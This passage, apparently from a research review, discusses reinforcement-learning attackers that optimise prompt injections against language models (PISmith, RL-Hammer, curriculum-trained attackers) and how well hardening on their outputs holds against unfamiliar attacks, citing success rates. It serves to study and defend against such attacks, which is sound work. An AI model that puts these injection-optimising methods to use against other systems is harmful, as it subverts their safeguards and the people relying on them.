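| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red | No, but it could query the model | 84% of scenarios, on GPT-5.1 | Under 4% of attempts | Not reported |

The KataGo figures are for 4,096 visits, and those in the first row compare the December 2023 and May 2024 versions. Gemini's last figure comes from different scenarios than the first two, and the GPT-5.6 row counts scenarios before hardening and attempts afterwards. The sizes of the drops can't be compared across rows.

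### When the attacker has nothing to learn from

Retraining is also less informative when the attacker never succeeds, because reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. *RAISED* (2026) reports that the reward for PISmith, a method for optimising injections, stayed at zero throughout against most combinations of model and defence. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness.

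The remedy in *Climbing the Hill* (2026) is to train the attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. Tests with the resulting attacker showed that leading models and defences were still vulnerable. The Go adversaries were trained on a similar curriculum, against opponents that used increasing amounts of search. Even a small attacker can find errors that standard attacks miss. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that fixed-template injections never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, but a trained attacker less than a fortieth of its size succeeded 21.88% of the time.

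An attacker with a high success rate may still be a poor source of training examples, as TextFooler was for text classifiers. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) hardened one copy of a language model on the output of each of two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith had succeeded on 68.75% of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Yet the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy hardened with PISmith and 27.5% against the one hardened with RL-Hammer. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to attackers repeating a few strategies in different words. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found similar repetition in RL-Hammer's examples, which were concentrated on two templates, and found that training on them did not help against other strategies.

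He and colleagues therefore rewarded their own attacker for successes that its earlier strategies couldn't explain. On one benchmark, strong searches that adapted to each task had success rates of 0% to 10% against the three models hardened this way. But these searches only revised their text between attempts, and He and colleagues did not train a new attacker on the hardened models.
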